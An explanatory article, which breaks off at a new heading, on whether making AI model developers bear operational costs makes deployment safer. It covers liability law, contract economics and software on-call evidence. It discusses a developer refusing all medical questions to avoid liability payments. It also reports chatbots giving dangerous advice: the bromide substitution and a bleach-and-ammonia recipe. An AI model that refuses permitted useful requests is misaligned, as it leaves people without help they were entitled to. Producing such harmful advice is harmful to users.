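# Does making AI model developers responsible for operations make deployment safer?

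## What operational responsibility means for a model developer

Operational responsibility means having to bear the consequences of a product after it goes into use. Software engineers know the idea as "you build it, you run it", and some economists similarly argue about contracts that people build more reliable things when they must bear the consequences of how those things perform. This argument is harder to apply to a foundation model, a large AI model that one company trains for general use and other firms turn into many different applications. The company that trained the model seldom deals directly with the people its answers affect, because there are usually several other organisations between them.

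Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. A software firm sells the assistant as part of its patient-records system, another company trained the model it uses, and a cloud company hosts that model. A patient writes in about a sore wound from minor surgery, and the draft recommends an ointment. The patient's chart records an allergy to that ointment, but the software never passed that page to the model. A nurse with a long queue of messages approves the draft, and the patient ends up in the emergency department.

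The patient is invented, but hospitals have run live pilots of such drafting tools, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The pilots ran mainly inside the message inbox of Epic, a records-software vendor, often using OpenAI's GPT-4 with the hospital's own customisation. Clinicians had to edit nearly every draft. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* lists an allergy noted elsewhere in the chart as one of the risks for nurses who draft patient instructions this way. GPT-4 is now several generations old and newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still cannot use parts of the chart they are not given.

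### The chain from model to harm

The developer is the organisation that trains and releases a model. In the hospital case, it may hold a copy of the model's input and output text, depending on how the hospital accesses the model and how long the developer keeps data. It does not have the patient's chart or learn what happens to the patient. It can retrain the model or stop offering it.

The cloud host runs the machines. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay on monitoring AI after release, uses "host" for both cloud companies and developers that offer models to others. A host can tell which firms use which model and can cut a customer off, but it does not decide what the assistant asks.

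The application builder, here the records-software firm, makes that decision. Its code selects the pages of the chart, adds standing instructions and puts the draft on the nurse's screen. If somebody asked the firm to check, it could find out fairly quickly that its code had left out the allergy page.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model or an application built on one into use. It holds the patient's chart, receives the complaint and manages the staff. It can switch the assistant off or require a second check, but it cannot alter the model. The nurse, as the user, can rewrite a draft before it is sent. The patient is the first to know about the harm but may not know that a model wrote the advice.

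*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. Developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how the models will eventually be used, while users know the use but may not know the failure modes, so no one has complete information. The paper uses "deployer" for the firm between the developer and the user, whereas the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses it for the organisation at the end of the chain, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. The Act calls the developer of a model a "provider", and a firm that integrates a model into an AI system a "downstream provider".

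Who pays is a separate question that depends on the country. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The records-software firm would be liable as manufacturer if its product was defective. The model company could also be liable, as maker of a defective component, if the software firm integrated the model and the model made the whole product defective. The model company would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the design of the records software, which is roughly what happened with the missing allergy page. If both firms are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and no contract between them can remove that right. The patient could also bring an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital.

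It is unclear whether the directive covers bad advice. Under Recital 13, in the copy that Lexaris hosts, software is a product but information is not. A defendant could argue that a wrong sentence about ointment is information. The recital's examples of information are media files and e-books, and a drafting tool that omits an allergy looks more like faulty software, but the courts have not yet decided.

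An incident is an event in which an AI system in use leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Official definitions share this core but differ in scope, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The AI Act's "serious incident" includes serious harm to a person's health, so the allergic reaction counts only if it was severe enough. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, limits "critical safety incident" to events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control of a model, and the hospital case falls far outside it. The AI Incident Database, a public register, also accepts near misses. If the nurse had caught the mistake, the event would qualify for the database but not under either law. These differences matter to the developer because the definitions determine which events anyone has a duty to record.

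### Four parts that come apart

Operational responsibility has four parts. Cost is paying for failures, whether through damages, refunds or lost customers. Response is having to deal with them. Sight is learning that they happened. Control is being able to change or withdraw the product. A small team running its own website has all four, but when several organisations develop and deploy a product built on a foundation model, the parts are often split among them.

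| Position | Cost | Response | Sight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liable for a faulty model that runs on a customer's own servers | Damages | Only if the customer calls | None | Can offer a new version |
| Host that logs every exchange, with a contract that leaves losses to the customer | Possibly none | Outages | The text, not the outcome | Can cut off access |
| Hospital that uses the assistant | Patients' claims | Immediate | The harm, not its technical cause | Can switch the assistant off, cannot change the model |
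| Publisher of an open-weight model | Blame, sometimes damages | None by default | None | Cannot recall copies |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. For AI systems, the AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes a system out of service where people already use it. The publisher of an open-weight model can achieve something close to withdrawal by deleting the file from its own site, but it has no way to recall copies already in use. Publishers' financial liability also varies, because the product liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

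Some rules try to give responsibility to the party that is able to act on it. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after sale if the product is still within its control and the defects come from its software updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly assigns the handling of risks to parties that have the information, the capability, or the opportunity to develop the capability. Under the last criterion, a developer that could have arranged to hear about failures, but chose not to, cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

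Sources disagree about how much responsibility to place on the developer. Reed and colleagues object to placing it all on one party, since that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to the opposite abuse, in which software vendors have at times shifted risk management onto end users who lacked the practical means to do it. Both objections assume that assigning responsibility doesn't change who can see and control operations. But if a firm that must pay can also bargain for logs, incident reports and the right to push updates, its liability may lead it to gain that visibility and control. If confidentiality or the number of customers prevents such bargains, the firm still pays but learns little about how its model is used.

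Dividing duties within the developer does not solve the problem either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allocate four internal responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to allocate them and what staff, money and access to information each role needs. A developer could follow that advice carefully and still never hear of the patient, because the news would have to come from outside the company.

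### Reliability and deployment safety

A service is reliable when it works as specified, which includes responding promptly and not losing data. A deployment is safer when the model harms users or third parties less often and less severely. The two overlap, since an outage can hurt patients if medical staff depend on the system, but a service can also cause harm while working as specified.

Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes one such case. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three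 weeks in hospital. His decision to experiment on himself is part of the explanation. But the service had answered his question without any operational failure, so an engineer watching for outages would have seen nothing unusual.

When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but he now objected to what the answers left out. Omissions are even harder for an operator to catch. Disputes over medical advice also continue in court. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports on a 2026 case that accuses OpenAI of failing to safeguard people who ask about their health. The allegation again concerns a service that was running and answering questions.

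Measures that improve reliability can therefore leave safety unchanged or even make it slightly worse, since a service with fewer outages also delivers more bad answers. Measures that improve safety can also make a service less useful. A chatbot that refused every medical question would have kept the man from taking bromide on its advice, but it would have been useless to most of the people who asked. So evidence that an arrangement reduces outages is only indirect evidence that it reduces harm.

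### The causal claim in steps

The argument for giving developers operational responsibility is a causal one, and it has four steps:

1. The consequences of a failure reach the builder.
2. The builder learns what caused the failure.
3. The builder is able to act on that cause.
4. The action reduces harm.

Developers also fix faults for other reasons, such as finding them in a test before release, so a safe model does not by itself prove that the steps worked. Any of the steps can also fail.

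Companies that build AI systems often don't bear the consequences of the harm those systems cause. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the material risks that companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose in their filings. Half the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed, before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The likeliest explanation, which the researchers favour, is that when harm is spread thinly over the public, no particular person has a claim, so the harm costs the company little. However, they observed disclosures, not costs, so some companies may have paid for harms without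 disclosing them. Their sample also excludes private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic during the study period, so it provides limited evidence about the developers of the leading models.

Even when a developer learns of a failure, it may not be able to tell what caused it. In the hospital case, the developer's records would show a question about a sore wound and a sensible recommendation of ointment. The exchange would look faultless because the text doesn't mention the allergy. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a failure involving several components. An employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component fetches recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second classifies the remark as a mental health crisis, and a third, an open-weight model, writes a reply based on that classification.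 The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each organisation sees only the component it manages, so nobody can easily tell which one caused a passing complaint to be escalated. Neumann and Singh add that open model weights do not help much, because the software around the model can remain closed.

Information about causes would have to reach the model's developer, but much of the information the law requires goes from the developer towards the user. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes this for a hiring tool under the AI Act: the model's developer gives documentation to the firm that builds the tool, the builder gives instructions to the employer, and the employer explains its decision to the applicant. The Act also defines monitoring after sale, in which providers collect experience from use, but the definition covers providers of AI systems.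 In the hospital case, that is primarily the records-software firm, and the model's developer learns only what that firm passes on.

Who can fix a fault depends on where it lies. If the software left out the allergy page, the developer cannot fix the problem, but the application builder can do so in an afternoon. If the model tends to overlook allergies that are in the text, only the developer can correct this at the source, and the correction changes the product for every other customer too. For an open-weight model, the correction reaches only those who download the new version.

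Finally, a builder can respond to a danger without reducing it. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a bot, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that suggested recipes from ingredients shoppers typed in. The Decoder reported that when a user entered water, bleach and ammonia, the bot returned an "aromatic water mix" that would give off deadly gas. In notices quoted by Gizmodo, the chain told shoppers that no human had reviewed the recipes and that it did not vouch for their being "suitable for consumption". Such notices may lower a company's expected costs and make some shoppers more careful, but they don't change the recipe. A filter that rejected anything other than food would have blocked the bleach, but a company that considers only its own exposure could reasonably find a notice cheaper.

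## Why bearing later costs should change how something is built

Pak'nSave's notice illustrates a general problem. A company that bears a product's later costs will look for ways to cut them, and some of those ways do nothing for users or leave them worse off. In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, Hart (2003) built a small mathematical model of this problem for public-private partnerships, in which a government hires one firm to build a facility, such as a prison, and then run it. Economists call this bundling. The government could instead hire one firm to build the facility and later pay another to run it.

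### Two ways to cut running costs

The builder in Hart's model can do more than the contract asks in two ways. It can build an airier prison, which is more pleasant and easier to run. Or it can install an electric fence so that the prison needs fewer guards, though the government did not have that kind of prison in mind. Both investments lower running costs, but the airier building improves the service and the fence worsens it. The contract cannot require or forbid either investment because a court could not verify what the builder did.

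The benefit to society is B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e) and the running cost is C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e), where i is spending on the good investment and e is spending on the bad one. A separate builder receives a fixed price P₀ and keeps P₀ − i − e, so it does best by spending nothing on either. A bundled builder receives P, pays the running costs and keeps P − C − i − e. It spends on each investment until the last pound spent saves one pound of running costs, which means γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1. Society would do best if the builder spent more on the good investment, until β′(i) + γ′(i) = 1, and nothing on the bad one.

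Suppose there are only two measures, A and B, and the builder can take or leave each one.

| Measure | Cost to build | Saving in running costs | Effect on users | Gain to a separate builder | Gain to a bundled builder | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | +10 | −4 | +2 | +12 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −5 | −1 | +2 | −3 |

A separate builder takes neither measure, so the total gain is 0. A bundled builder takes both, and the total is 12 − 3 = 9. If B harms users by 20 instead of 5, the builder still gains 2 from it, but the total becomes 12 − 18 = −6. Bundling is worse than separation once the harm exceeds 14. The builder takes B however much it harms users, because it doesn't count their losses. It also ignores their gains, so if A cost 7, a bundled builder would skip it to avoid losing 1, even though A would produce a total gain of 9.

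The builder need not run the prison itself. If it hires another firm to run it, it has to cover that firm's costs, so it still profits from lowering them. The model therefore addresses only cost among the four parts of operational responsibility. Hart's builder already knows how each investment will affect running costs and is free to make it, whereas a model developer often lacks that knowledge and sometimes lacks the control.

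### A laboratory test

In *Public–private partnerships versus traditional procurement*, Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz (2013) tested whether people respond to bundling as the theory predicts. Kusterer (2014) gives the full design in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*. Students at the University of Cologne played for money in groups, with one student as the government. In the bundled version, three others competed to build and run a facility. In the separate version, three competed to build it and another three to run it.

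The winning builder could make a good investment, a bad one, both or neither. Running costs started at 24 and the government's benefit at 48. Each investment cost 4 and cut running costs by 12. The good one also raised the government's benefit by 12, while the bad one lowered it by 12. The total gain was therefore 24 with neither investment, 40 with both and 44 with the good one alone. In two further versions, the winner of the government's contract could hire the other firm. 400 students took part, in 16 groups per version, and each group played 20 rounds.

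| Arrangement | Made the good investment | Made the bad investment | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm builds and runs | 98.8% | 95.0% | 39.95 |
| The government hires separate firms | 49.1% | 2.5% | 33.71 |
| The builder wins the contract and hires an operator | 85.9% | 75.6% | 38.16 |
| The operator wins the contract and hires a builder | 28.4% | 14.4% | 29.11 |

Bundled builders did almost exactly what the theory predicts. Separate builders made the good investment more often than it predicts, about half the time, although it earned them nothing in that round. The same people played together for 20 rounds, and many of the students playing the government paid more than the lowest bid. When they did, the builder made only the good investment in 66% of cases. In the last round, with no future business to protect, only one separate builder in 16 made the good investment.

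So the prospect of repeat business can partly replace bundling, and it encouraged the good investment without the bad one. A model developer also wants its customers to come back, but the patient in the hospital example did not choose the model and cannot switch to another.

The hiring versions resemble arrangements in the AI industry. A software firm that wins a hospital's contract and licenses a model at a fixed price is like the operator that hires a builder, the arrangement that produced the smallest amount of good investment. A developer that sells a finished service and rents machines from a cloud company is more like the builder that hires an operator. The results support the claim that builders respond to running costs. But because the experimenters chose numbers that favoured bundling and told the players what each investment would do, the results do not show whether the good investments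 outweigh the bad ones in any real industry.

### What a contract can specify

Hart concludes from the model that separate contracts work well when the buyer can specify the building but not the service, and that bundling works well in the opposite case. In the example with measures A and B, a buyer who could write A into the building contract would pay 4 for it and gain 12 overall, and nobody would have a reason to take B. Under a bundled contract that made the operator pay 5 for the harm B does to users, B would cost the operator 6 and save it only 3, so the operator would not take it. Hart tentatively suggests separate contracts for prisons and schools, and bundling for hospitals, since measuring how a hospital treats its patients may be easier than specifying such a complex building.

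A foundation model meets half of the condition for bundling. The "building" is very hard to specify, because no customer could write down what the model's parameters should be. Parts of the service are easy to specify. A hospital can demand a certain uptime, a maximum response time and a price per request, and pay less when the developer misses them. Harm is much harder to put in a contract. The hospital would have to define bad advice in advance, find it among thousands of drafts and show that the model was at fault, and the harm may fall on people outside the contract. Making developers bear running costs should therefore make models cheaper and more dependable to run. Whether it also makes them safer depends on how the cheapest ways of cutting those costs affect people.

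Some ways of reducing a developer's later costs would also make users safer. For example, a developer that has to handle complaints might train its model to ask about allergies before it recommends a medicine, which would mean fewer complaints and fewer allergic reactions.

Refusing useful requests can be a measure of type B. Suppose a developer must pay 100 whenever records show that a medical answer harmed someone. Out of 1,000 medical questions, 5 lead to a payment, and the other 995 answers are worth 2 each to the people who asked. If the model refuses all 1,000, the developer has no failures on record, saves 500 and loses, say, 100 in business, for a net gain of 400. If the payments match the harm, the refusals prevent 500 worth of harm but deprive people of useful answers worth 1,990.

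Competition limits this, because people notice a refusal and can try another chatbot. If refusals cost the developer more than 500 in lost business, it would keep answering. Other type B measures are harder for customers to notice. For example, a developer that pays only for recorded failures could reduce both its payments and its storage costs by keeping fewer records.

Bundling does nothing to encourage precautions that raise running costs. Iossa and Martimort (2008), in *The Simple Micro-Economics of Public-Private Partnerships*, mention early British partnership schools that had few windows. Daylight is good for pupils, but windows raise maintenance costs because vandals break them. An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to have a second model check every answer. The check may catch dangerous advice, but it uses computing power each time, so a developer concerned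 only with its running costs would leave it out.

### Effort follows measurement

Customers could respond by attaching penalties to whatever they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire when a worker has several tasks and the customer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

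According to the theory, if measurement is exact, the bonus for an extra hour of measured work should equal the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour spent on uptime is worth 10 and takes half an hour away from looking for harmful answers. If an hour of looking for them is worth 12, the bonus should be 10 − 6 = 4. If it is worth 30, the formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, which would mean paying engineers for downtime. Engineers could cause as much downtime as they liked, so it is better to offer no bonus.

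Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a penalty for delay, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner also wants care and good advice, which are hard to measure. If those are essential and compete with speed for the contractor's attention, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to focus only on speed, and a flat fee is better. This assumes that contractors will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Clauses on timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and check quality.

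A contract that penalises an AI developer for outages but not for harmful answers could make deployment less safe than a contract with no penalties, if preventing outages takes time away from preventing harmful answers. Engineers' limited hours suggest that it does. But logs, alarms and tools for rollback (returning a live service to an earlier version) can help with both problems. When work on one task makes the other easier, the formula gives a larger bonus for the measured task, and an uptime penalty would also improve safety somewhat.

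Kusterer also reports an experiment on conflicting tasks with 474 participants. A merchant had two products to sell and hired either one sales representative for both or one for each. Promoting a product raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points. In some versions, the tasks conflicted because promoting one product also cut the other's chance of selling by 30 points. A single representative facing this conflict promoted both products significantly less often than representatives did in the other versions. Yet merchants in the conflict versions earned slightly more on average with one representative than with two, which the theory had not predicted. This was partly because some representatives responded to generous pay by promoting both products anyway.

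One remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weaker ones. A developer could pay its reliability engineers partly by uptime and its safety staff a fixed salary. This conflicts with "you build it, you run it", which puts the same engineers in charge of everything. Rules can also substitute for incentives. If no model may go live before someone has reviewed it for harm, staff will give the review some attention even though no bonus depends on it.

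### Risk and the length of the commitment

A firm that bears running costs also bears the risk that they rise by chance, and it will charge for that risk. In Iossa and Martimort's model, running costs depend partly on chance and partly on the firm's effort, which the buyer cannot see. When the buyer leaves the firm with a larger share of the costs, the firm puts in more effort, but the premium it demands for the risk grows with the square of that share.

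The best share of running costs for a firm to bear depends on how much it dislikes risk, multiplied by the variance of those costs. If that product is 1, a firm that only runs the facility should bear half the running costs. Suppose the firm also builds the facility, and each unit of care in building saves half a unit of running costs and also brings society one unit of benefit. The best share then rises to about 78%, because bearing running costs now gives the firm a reason to build carefully too. If the product is 9, the best share is 10% for a firm that only runs the facility and 17% for one that also builds it.

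Applied to AI, this suggests that a developer should bear most of the cost of routine failures, which vary little from month to month, and a smaller share of the cost of rare disasters. This is uncomfortable because disasters are what people most want developers to prevent. The argument for a smaller share is weaker for a large company with many products, which can absorb a loss that would ruin a start-up. The calculation also leaves out people outside the contract, who might prefer the developer to carry more of the risk whatever premium it charges.

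Long commitments have a similar trade-off. Suppose a firm earns its money from users' fees for a fixed number of years, then returns the facility to the government. A longer period gives the firm more reason to attract users but exposes it to more uncertainty about demand. With an interest rate of 5%, the formula in Iossa and Martimort gives a best length of about 14 years if the risk product is 1, and under 6 years if it is 3.

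Contracts also go out of date. Partnerships typically last 20 to 35 years, and if needs change quickly, a buyer may do better to wait and sign a separate contract for operations once it knows what it wants. Iossa and Martimort show that waiting is better when how something is built has only a small effect on running costs. They note that the British Treasury came to advise against partnerships for IT projects.

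Foundation models change much faster than court IT systems, but this is a weaker argument against bundling than it looks, because a developer that hosts its own model can change both the model and its terms every few months. It bears the running costs without being tied to a 20-year specification. But the developer still trains the model before anyone knows all its uses, so a contract signed at that point could not list the harms to avoid, however short its term.

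Bundling can also give the builder a financial interest in later problems. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *How (Not) to Foster Innovations in Public Infrastructure Projects*, cite a study of hospital partnerships in which firms had a reason not to make buildings easy to adapt, because they could charge for alterations later. A developer that charged extra for safety filters would have a similar reason to release a model that needed them.

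Another disadvantage of bundling building with operation is that the builder may learn things the buyer doesn't know. In the model in *Public-private partnerships versus traditional procurement* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2012), a builder that also operates the project may spend money to find out early what future changes will cost, just to bargain for a better price. In that model, separate contracts do better if the buyer can measure the builder's effort precisely and reward it directly, while bundling does better if the measure is poor. Customers can hardly tell how hard a developer has worked on safety, which for now favours bundling, but good independent audits would weaken that argument.

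### Losses that several parties share

In the discussion so far, one firm has borne all the running costs. But in the hospital example, the developer, the records-software firm and the hospital could all have prevented the allergic reaction, and each might pay part of the bill. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the classic analysis of such situations. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes the problem as how to pay team members who can see the team's total output but not one another's effort.

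Suppose the reaction costs 90 and the three organisations each bear 30. The developer could have prevented it for 40. That would have saved the group 90 but the developer only 30, so the developer does nothing. The other two reason the same way about their own precautions. With six organisations, each would bear 15, and even a precaution that cost 20 would not be worth taking for any one of them. The others could pool their money to pay the developer to act if they could see what it did, but they see only whether a patient was hurt.

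One solution is to charge each organisation the full 90, which would give each enough reason to spend 40 on prevention if the others did nothing. But the three would then pay 270 for a harm of 90, and an outsider, perhaps a regulator, would have to keep the other 180. As Rasmusen (1987) summarises the result in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, a contract whose payments do not add up to the team's output can get the right effort from members who are indifferent to risk, but it generally fails if they dislike risk. Rasmusen instead proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the outcome is bad. This needs no outsider to keep the money, but a hospital seems unlikely to sign one.

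EU rules let a patient claim full compensation from either liable firm, but this does not remove the problem. If the firms then split the bill, each still pays for only part of the harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that each task should be the responsibility of just one agent. If the tasks can be separated, the software firm could be responsible for what reaches the model and the developer for what the model does with it. This works only if someone can determine which of them was at fault.

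## Evidence from software teams that run what they build

In the early 2000s Amazon split its website's software into hundreds of small services, such as the one that works out a product's sales rank, and put one team in charge of each. The website had started as a single large program on top of shared databases. By 2001 the program could no longer keep up with the company's growth, and because many teams shared the same code and data, nobody clearly owned any of it. After the split, each team decided what its service should do, then designed, built and operated it. Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, summarised this arrangement as "You build it, you run it" in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006).

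Vogels said that giving developers operational work had greatly improved the services, because it brought them into daily contact with their running software and with customers. Many employees also had to spend time with customer service every two years, listening to calls and answering emails. Vogels's argument is more about information than money. According to Increment's *Who owns on-call?* (2017), Amazon's developers are on call for their own services, taking turns answering alarms at any hour. Of the four parts of operational responsibility, an Amazon team had response, sight and control. The company bore most of the fourth, cost, and the engineers' share was mainly lost time and sleep.

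### From an alarm to a design change

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service one evening, and 4% of payments soon start to fail. Monitoring software alerts the developer on call. She sees that the failures began with the new version and restores the old one. Payments recover within 12 minutes, but the fault is still in the new code.

The next day her team reviews what happened. The new version opened a separate database connection for every payment until it reached the database's connection limit. The team's tests had simulated too few shoppers to reach that limit. The team rewrites the service to reuse connections and changes the release process so that each new version first goes to 1% of shoppers. The case for putting developers on call rests on these two changes, since an operator who knew nothing about the code could have done the rollback.

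Google's *On-Call* describes a similar process at Evernote, which makes a note-taking app. Alarms that need immediate action go to the engineer on call, less urgent ones go to the team by email for the next working day, and the rest only appear on a dashboard. For the most severe incidents, an incident manager takes over, and colleagues keep a record and handle communication. Evernote then writes a review and shares it widely within the company. The engineer on call has no project work that week and can start on the follow-up immediately. But Evernote's main on-call team looks after the company's infrastructure and did not write most of the features that run on it, so a company can have this process without making developers run what they build.

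### Google's error budget

At Google, specialists called site reliability engineers run some of the services. In 2017, Increment reported that these engineers ran only the most important and stable services, such as Gmail and Search, and that developers ran the rest.

This division of labour creates a conflict, because developers want to release new features, while the specialists answer the alarms when a release goes wrong and so have a reason to resist every change. Google's solution is the error budget, the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. If a bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes, about 13 minutes remain. A team with plenty of its budget left can take more risks, but under the usual policy, a team that has used up its budget stops releasing features and works on reliability until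 the service is back within its target.

The error budget therefore penalizes developers for failures even when somebody else answers the alarms. If a service stays unreliable, the specialists can also hand it back to its developers, who then have to answer the alarms themselves until it meets the agreed standard again.

Specialists can also improve software they did not write. Google describes a new team of seven, including four recent hires, that took over three services from colleagues in another city. The team cut the cost of the machines by 40% and automated releases with safety checks, while aiming for 99.98% availability, or about 26 minutes of downtime per quarter. This is the company's own account of one successful team, but it suggests that having the time and permission to change a service matters more for operators than having written it. Google asks its reliability engineers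 to spend at least half their time on projects rather than on alarms and routine work.

Google and many other companies hold "blameless" reviews, in which teams look for the conditions that allowed a mistake and avoid punishing the person who made it. In the checkout example, the team would ask why the tests missed the connection limit, and nobody would lose a bonus. This practice is hard to reconcile with the economic argument for operational responsibility, in which builders take care because failures have consequences for them. Blameless reviews are based on the idea that engineers who fear punishment leave out the details that would explain a failure. A company that makes failures more painful for individuals may therefore learn less about their causes.

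An error budget for harmful answers, like a contract that penalises them, would work only if somebody could find them. It would also count minor and serious harms equally. If a hospital's assistant wrote 10,000 drafts a month, a target of 99.9% safe drafts would allow 10 unsafe ones, whether they caused rashes or deaths.

### What companies report about the change

Increment spoke with more than thirty industry leaders about who answers alarms at their companies. Most of the companies had once had developers who wrote software and a separate operations team that ran it. They reported that the old arrangement couldn't keep up with their growth, and that developers who weren't on call felt little ownership and built unreliable systems. By 2017 they had divided the work in several ways:

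| Company | Who answered alarms in 2017 | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Developers, with a central team for large outages | The people who know a service best should repair it |
| Airbnb | Developers | A separate team made the wrong people responsible for repairs |
| Datadog | Developers and reliability engineers together | Each shift needs experts in the code and in reliability |
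| PagerDuty | Reliability engineers for infrastructure, developers for everything above it | Faster releases and fewer dependencies between teams |
| Slack | A central operations team, with developers as a second line | Hardware and network faults had caused most of the trouble |

Slack added a second on-call line because, according to its director of operations, software bugs were becoming much more common than infrastructure faults, and only the developers knew how to fix them. On this account, putting developers on call helps because alarms reach people who can act on them, and it would help even if being woken at night didn't motivate the developers. Spotify moved operations work to developers because it had relied on a small operations team and couldn't hire quickly enough as it grew.

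All of this evidence comes from people describing their own companies' decisions. Vogels gave no failure rates to support his claim about quality, and Amazon had also split up its software, which could have improved reliability by itself. Companies that tried the arrangement and gave it up are also less likely to appear in an article about an industry trend.

None of these accounts compares how often the same services failed before and after their developers went on call, and none includes a control group. A company with 40 teams could run a useful experiment by choosing 20 at random, putting their developers on call, and comparing the harm to users between the two groups after a year. Comparing Google's specialist-run services with its developer-run ones would be misleading because the specialists accept only stable services, which would look more reliable even if the specialists contributed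 nothing.

### The DORA surveys

The largest body of data comes from DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. DORA grew out of DevOps, a movement to bring software development and operations together, and surveyed technology workers every year for more than a decade.

*Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report* (Stanke, 2023) reports that, in the 2022 survey, faster and smoother software delivery went with better results for the organisation only when its services were reliable. When they were unreliable, better delivery had no effect or even a negative one. Most respondents said they used practices like those of Google's reliability engineers, but teams that used them only lightly tended to have less reliable services than teams that did not use them. Teams that used them extensively had more reliable services.

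DORA interprets this as a J-curve, in which reliability gets worse before it improves. That may be right, since a team has to learn new tools while it keeps the service running. But the analysis compared teams at different levels of adoption and did not follow the same teams over time. Teams with troubled services may be more likely to start using these practices, in which case their poor reliability came before the practices. The practices also include much more than who answers alarms, so the result does not isolate the effect of putting developers on call.

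Self-reports are a further weakness. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. People may judge the reliability of their services better than their own speed, since outages are hard to miss, but a survey cannot confirm this. In *DORA 2025* (2025), RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts Google among its clients, also doubts that employees will report candidly that they are less effective than they should be. Comparing editions is difficult too because, as RedMonk explains, DORA regrouped its measures in 2024 and dropped its ranking of teams from "low" to "elite" in 2025.

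DORA's 2025 survey drew nearly 5,000 respondents and focused on AI-assisted work. DORA measures software delivery by throughput, which is how quickly and how often changes reach users, and by instability. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability.

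DORA also tested whether instability did less harm to teams that used AI heavily, perhaps because they could repair faults faster, and found no sign that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Yet respondents who used AI more also reported better code. One explanation is that each change is slightly better, but the number of changes grows faster than teams can check and release them safely.

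The number of failures can grow quickly when a team releases more often and a larger share of its releases fail. For example, a team that goes from 100 releases a month with a 5% failure rate to 200 with a 6% failure rate goes from 5 failures a month to 12. The people who built the service may then have less time to investigate each failure.

In 2026, Spotify's monthly code changes had more than doubled as AI sped up development. The company reviewed its quality and reliability controls in response and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Its developers had been on call for years, so Spotify evidently did not consider on-call duty enough protection against a much larger volume of changes.

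The 2025 figures are already old for this purpose. When DORA ran the survey that summer, 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent that works largely unsupervised. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no 2026 edition. Circei, whose company sells tools for measuring software teams, regrets losing a neutral benchmark but thinks an annual survey had become too slow for AI. DORA did publish a report on the returns from AI in May 2026. *DOP 365* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast episode about it, says the report's message is that AI adds to the problems of organisations with weak engineering, and mentions a dip in productivity in the first one to three months.

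### Who wrote the code and who answers for it

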